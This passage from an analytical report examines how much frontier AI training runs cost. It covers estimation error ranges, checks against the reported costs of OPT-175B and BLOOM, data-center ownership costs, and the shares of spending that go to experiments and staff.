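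But the published costs have grown by less than 3.5 times a year. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the table's figures rise 250-fold in just over five years, or 2.9 times a year, and from GPT-4 to Grok 4 they rise 3.0 times a year. These comparisons use only a few record-setting runs with uncertain costs, so they can't replace a regression. They still suggest that the cost of the largest runs has grown closer to 3 times a year, at the upper edge of the paper's interval, than to 2.4.

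### Company-wide spending

AI companies' total spending on computing is much larger and better documented. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that this spending has grown about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

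These rates don't measure the growth in training costs. Company-wide spending also includes experiments, abandoned models and the computing needed to serve customers, and any of these can grow while the final run stays the same size. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. For two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12% and 23% over roughly the following year. The final run for OpenAI's GPT-5 was smaller than the one for GPT-4.5, yet Epoch AI reports that the company's research compute spending was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

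The totals do show that a billion-dollar run is affordable, since it would cost about a tenth of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in that quarter.

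## How accurate are the estimates, and what do they leave out?

The cost of any single model is much less certain than the growth rate, because errors in the 41 estimates partly cancel out in the trend. Cottier and colleagues estimate a 90% probability that the true amortized cost of a model trained on GPUs is between 0.3 and 4 times their figure.

### The simulated error ranges

They got this range from a simulation. First they gave each input a range of plausible values. The factor that converts the price of a chip into its share of a server, for example, got a 90% range of 1.3 to 2.1, which is wider than the 1.4 to 1.7 they had found in price data. The program then drew random values for all the inputs and calculated the resulting costs with the usual formula. Most inputs followed a log-normal distribution, which suits quantities that could be wrong by a multiple. Dividing the simulated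 costs by their median gave the relative error:

| | Trained on GPUs | Trained on TPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Amortized cost | 0.3× to 4× | 0.2× to 5× |
| Acquisition cost | 0.5× to 2× | 0.2× to 4× |

Two inputs cause most of the spread. The price of a chip should be right to within a factor of 2 for GPUs and 4 for TPUs, and the number of chip-hours to within a factor of 3. For GPUs, errors by factors of 2 and 3 would multiply to 6 if they always went in the same direction, but independent errors often offset each other. Adding the squares of their logarithms and taking the square root gives √(ln²2 + ln²3) ≈ 1.30, or a factor of about 3.7, which is close to the simulated range for GPUs.

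For GPT-4, this means the amortized cost, estimated at $40 million, could be between $12 million and $160 million. The acquisition cost would be between $400 million and $1.6 billion. Gemini Ultra's amortized range is $6 million to $150 million, so we can't tell from the estimates which of the two models cost more.

The ranges describe a typical model, and the same percentages apply to every model trained on GPUs. Because OpenAI disclosed so little, the estimate for GPT-4 is probably less accurate than its range suggests. The simulation also covers only errors in the inputs, not costs missing from the formula.

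### Two checks against reported costs

Very few developers have published both the computing they used and what it cost. Cottier and colleagues found two models to check their method against:

| Model | Reported or inferred cost | Cloud estimate | Amortized estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | $1.98 million | $1.5 million | $0.7 million |
| BLOOM | About $1.2 million | $2.0 million | $0.8–0.9 million |

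The cost of OPT-175B is 793.5 hours of training multiplied by $2,500 an hour. The hourly figure comes from a logbook that Meta's engineers kept during the run. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of online course notes, quotes the logbook's warning that "letting nodes idle costs $2500/hour". The figure is therefore a round number from a reminder to staff rather than an invoice. It is about $2.50 per GPU per hour, which looks like a rental price. *OPT-175B*, a page on Glenn K. Lockwood's website, concludes from the logbook that Meta trained the model on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The cloud estimate is therefore the fairer comparison, and it is 25% too low. The amortized estimate is 65% too low.

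The number of training hours seems to leave out downtime. Training OPT-175B took 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP. At the reported speed of 147 trillion operations per second per GPU, 1,024 GPUs running without a pause would need 793.5 hours, or 33 days. The actual run took 56 to 63 days. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, report that hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and the replacement of over 100 servers in two months. If Meta paid $2,500 for every hour of those 56 to 63 days, the run cost $3.4 million to $3.8 million, which is about five times the amortized estimate and outside the simulated range.

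The only known cost for BLOOM is that of the whole project, listed in the grant description as €3 million. The final training run used about 37% of the project's energy. If it also accounted for 37% of the spending, it cost about $1.2 million, which is between the two estimates and closer to the amortized one. This inference is rather loose. BLOOM's Hugging Face page gives the cost, including preliminary experiments, as the equivalent of $2 million to $5 million in cloud computing, and 37% of that is $0.7 million to $1.9 million. Almost any estimate the method could have produced would fall in or near that range.

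The two checks suggest that the method gives a reasonable price for an hour on an A100 in 2021 and 2022, and that amortized costs are more likely to be too low than too high. For GPT-4, though, the biggest uncertainty is how many chip-hours OpenAI used. The checks don't test that estimate, because the developers of OPT-175B and BLOOM had published details of their training. GPT-4's estimated cost is also about 50 times higher than those models', and neither check shows what discount a buyer gets on an order that large or how much time a much bigger cluster loses to failures.

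### Buildings, financing and maintenance

Amortized cost covers chips, servers, networking and electricity. It leaves out the data center building, its cooling and power equipment, financing, maintenance, data center staff and the acquisition of training data.

A later model from Epoch AI, published by Amelia Michael and Ben Cottier in May 2026, shows how much most of these items matter. It describes a typical one-gigawatt AI data center that a large US cloud company owns and fills with NVIDIA's GB200 servers. The data center costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. The total cost of ownership is about $8.5 billion a year, and servers account for 60% of it.

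To turn up-front spending into a yearly cost, Epoch AI multiplies it by a capital recovery factor. This is the fixed yearly payment that pays back an investment over its lifetime, including a return for the investors:

capital recovery factor = d × (1 + d)ⁿ ÷ ((1 + d)ⁿ − 1)

Here d is the yearly rate of return and n is the lifetime in years. The factor is 0.24 for servers and networking, which is what a five-year life and a return of 6.4% would give, and 0.13 for facilities. "The rising costs of training frontier AI models" instead charges for the value that hardware loses, so its charge falls as the hardware ages:

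| Age of hardware | Paper's yearly charge, as a share of purchase price | 2026 model's charge |
|---|---|---|
| New | 32% | 24% |
| 1 year | 23% | 24% |
| 2 years | 17% | 24% |
| 3 years | 12% | 24% |

The paper's method gives a higher cost than the 2026 model for a run on new chips and a lower cost for a run on older chips. The two charges are equal when the hardware is about 11 months old. Over the first five years, the paper's charges add up to 80% of the purchase price, compared with 120% at the 2026 model's fixed rate. Half of the difference is the return on capital, which the paper omits. The other half is the hardware's assumed remaining value after five years.

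BLOOM's hardware was about 19 months old when training started. At the fixed rate of 24%, its hardware cost would rise from $0.79 million to $0.97 million. The 2026 figures imply that servers and networking make up about 68% of the yearly cost of a data center. If the same was true of BLOOM's data center, the run cost about $1.4 million in total, compared with an amortized estimate of under $0.9 million. The $1.4 million total is rough because it applies the cost shares of a new American facility to an older French one.

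Buildings and financing account for most of what is missing. In the 2026 model, the assumed electricity price, load and overhead imply an energy bill of about $0.6 billion a year. That leaves $0.3 billion, or less than 4% of the yearly total, for maintenance, staff, land, taxes and water. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that each gigawatt of server power requires $14 billion for buildings and other items on top of $30 billion for computing hardware. At that ratio, including these items would raise the cost of GPT-4's cluster from $800 million to about $1.2 billion.

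A weakness of the fuller model is that its estimate depends heavily on how long the hardware lasts. According to Epoch AI, the yearly cost would be about $13 billion if computing equipment lasted three years and $7 billion if it lasted seven.

### Experiments and staff

Cottier and colleagues estimated the development cost of GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. They scaled up the computing used for the final training run to include experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning, then added the pay of research staff.

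They assumed that total computing was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2. The evidence for this was thin:

- The smaller versions of GPT-3 took 14% as much computing as the main model, so the multiplier for GPT-3 was at least 1.14. The real value was almost certainly higher, since this leaves out failed runs and other experiments.
- About 63% of BLOOM's computing went to work other than the final run, which gives a multiplier of 2.7.
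- Zhang and colleagues put the total for OPT-175B at "roughly 2× higher" than the main run. The remark is in a footnote about carbon emissions and includes downtime.
- Across Meta's AI infrastructure, a published estimate had one unit of experimentation for every two of training, a multiplier of 1.5.

The upper limit of 4 is the authors' own judgment of what would be plausible if a developer needed several large experiments first.

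Staff cost is the number of contributors multiplied by the share of their time they spent on the model, their yearly pay and the length of the project. GPT-3 lists 25 contributors, GPT-4 lists 284 and Gemini Ultra lists 941. The share of time is mostly a guess. For models other than Gemini Ultra, Cottier and colleagues assumed that contributors spent between 5% and 80% of a full-time job on the model, with a median of 20%. Their pay figures, based on two salary websites, range from $210,000 to $690,000 a year including equity, benefits and taxes, with a median of $330,000. At these medians, GPT-4's contributors were equivalent to 57 full-time employees and cost about $19 million for each year of development.

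Staff made up 29–49% of the development cost, hardware 47–64% and energy 2–6%. Without equity, the staff share falls to 19–33%. Equity is hard to value at a young private company, such as OpenAI when it developed GPT-3. Gemini Ultra has the highest staff share, at 49%, which the authors consider unusual because Google's TPUs made the hardware cheap and the contributor list was very long. They assumed that 428 of the contributors had spent only about 1% of their time on the model, but thought the staff estimate might still be too high.

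The hardware cost of developing GPT-4, including experiments, was about $90 million. Since hardware was 47% to 64% of the total for the four models, the full development cost of GPT-4 was probably between $140 million and $190 million.

In 2023, Sam Altman put the cost of GPT-4 at over $100 million, but it is unclear which costs he included. TechSpot's *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* reports that he was asked at an MIT event whether training had cost $100 million, and that he did not elaborate on his answer. The full development cost fits his answer well. The final run plus some of the experiments at cloud prices would also fit, since the final run alone comes to $78 million at those prices. If he meant the amortized cost of the final run, the $40 million estimate is too low by a factor of at least 2.5, which is still within the simulated range.

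### How much do companies spend on experiments now?

Newer evidence suggests that experiments take a larger share of the computing. The best measurements come from the Allen Institute for AI, which develops the open OLMo models and has records of its own computing. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) reports that development took 680,000 of the 1.65 million GPU-hours used for a series of early models. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports 6.85 million out of 8.34 million for the newer Olmo 3.

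Denain and Wu compared companies' spending on final training runs with their total spending on computing for research and development. They took the totals for MiniMax and Z.ai from stock market filings and estimated the cost of the final runs from the computing used to train each released model.

| Developer | Final runs as a share of the total | Total ÷ final runs |
|---|---|---|
| Allen Institute, early OLMo models | 59% of GPU-hours | 1.7 |
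| Allen Institute, Olmo 3 | 18% of GPU-hours | 5.6 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | 22.6% of spending | 4.4 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 12.3% of spending | 8.1 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 9.6% of spending | 10.4 |

All but the first of these multipliers exceed the paper's upper limit of 4. The 2.2 multiplier could still be right for GPT-4, because developers now build models differently. After its initial training on text (pretraining), Olmo 3 went through several more stages, including reinforcement learning, which trains the model on problems with checkable answers. Each stage needed its own experiments. Morrison and colleagues found that development took over 91% of the computing in every post-training stage, compared with 68.5% in pretraining. For pretraining alone, the multiplier is about 3.2, within the paper's range. The table leaves out about 4.9 million GPU-hours used to generate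 Olmo 3's training data on a different type of chip.

The company figures are also hard to apply to a single model because a research budget pays for basic research, unreleased models and early work on later ones. Multiplying the cost of GPT-4's final run by 10.4 would give over $400 million, but much of that money would belong to other projects. A company's mix of products also affects the share it spends on final runs. Denain and Wu's median estimate is that about 40% of MiniMax's spending on final runs in 2025 went to a single video model, Hailuo 02. Excluding the Hailuo family lowers the company's share for final runs from 22.6% to 12.2%, but the lower figure is an underestimate because the research total still includes work on video.

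Final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, while developers wait for results or fix failed jobs. The timing is also approximate. Denain and Wu matched each company's spending with the models it released about a quarter later, to allow for the delay between training and release.

Company accounts also provide a comparison for staff costs. According to figures Epoch AI compiled for 2025, MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on R&D computing in nine months, and Z.ai spent $72 million and $183 million in six. Staff therefore made up 25% and 28% of the two costs combined, slightly below the paper's range of 29% to 49%, even though these figures include all employees, not only researchers. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D computing that year and $2.9 billion on staff and other expenses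 together, so its staff share was at most 41%.
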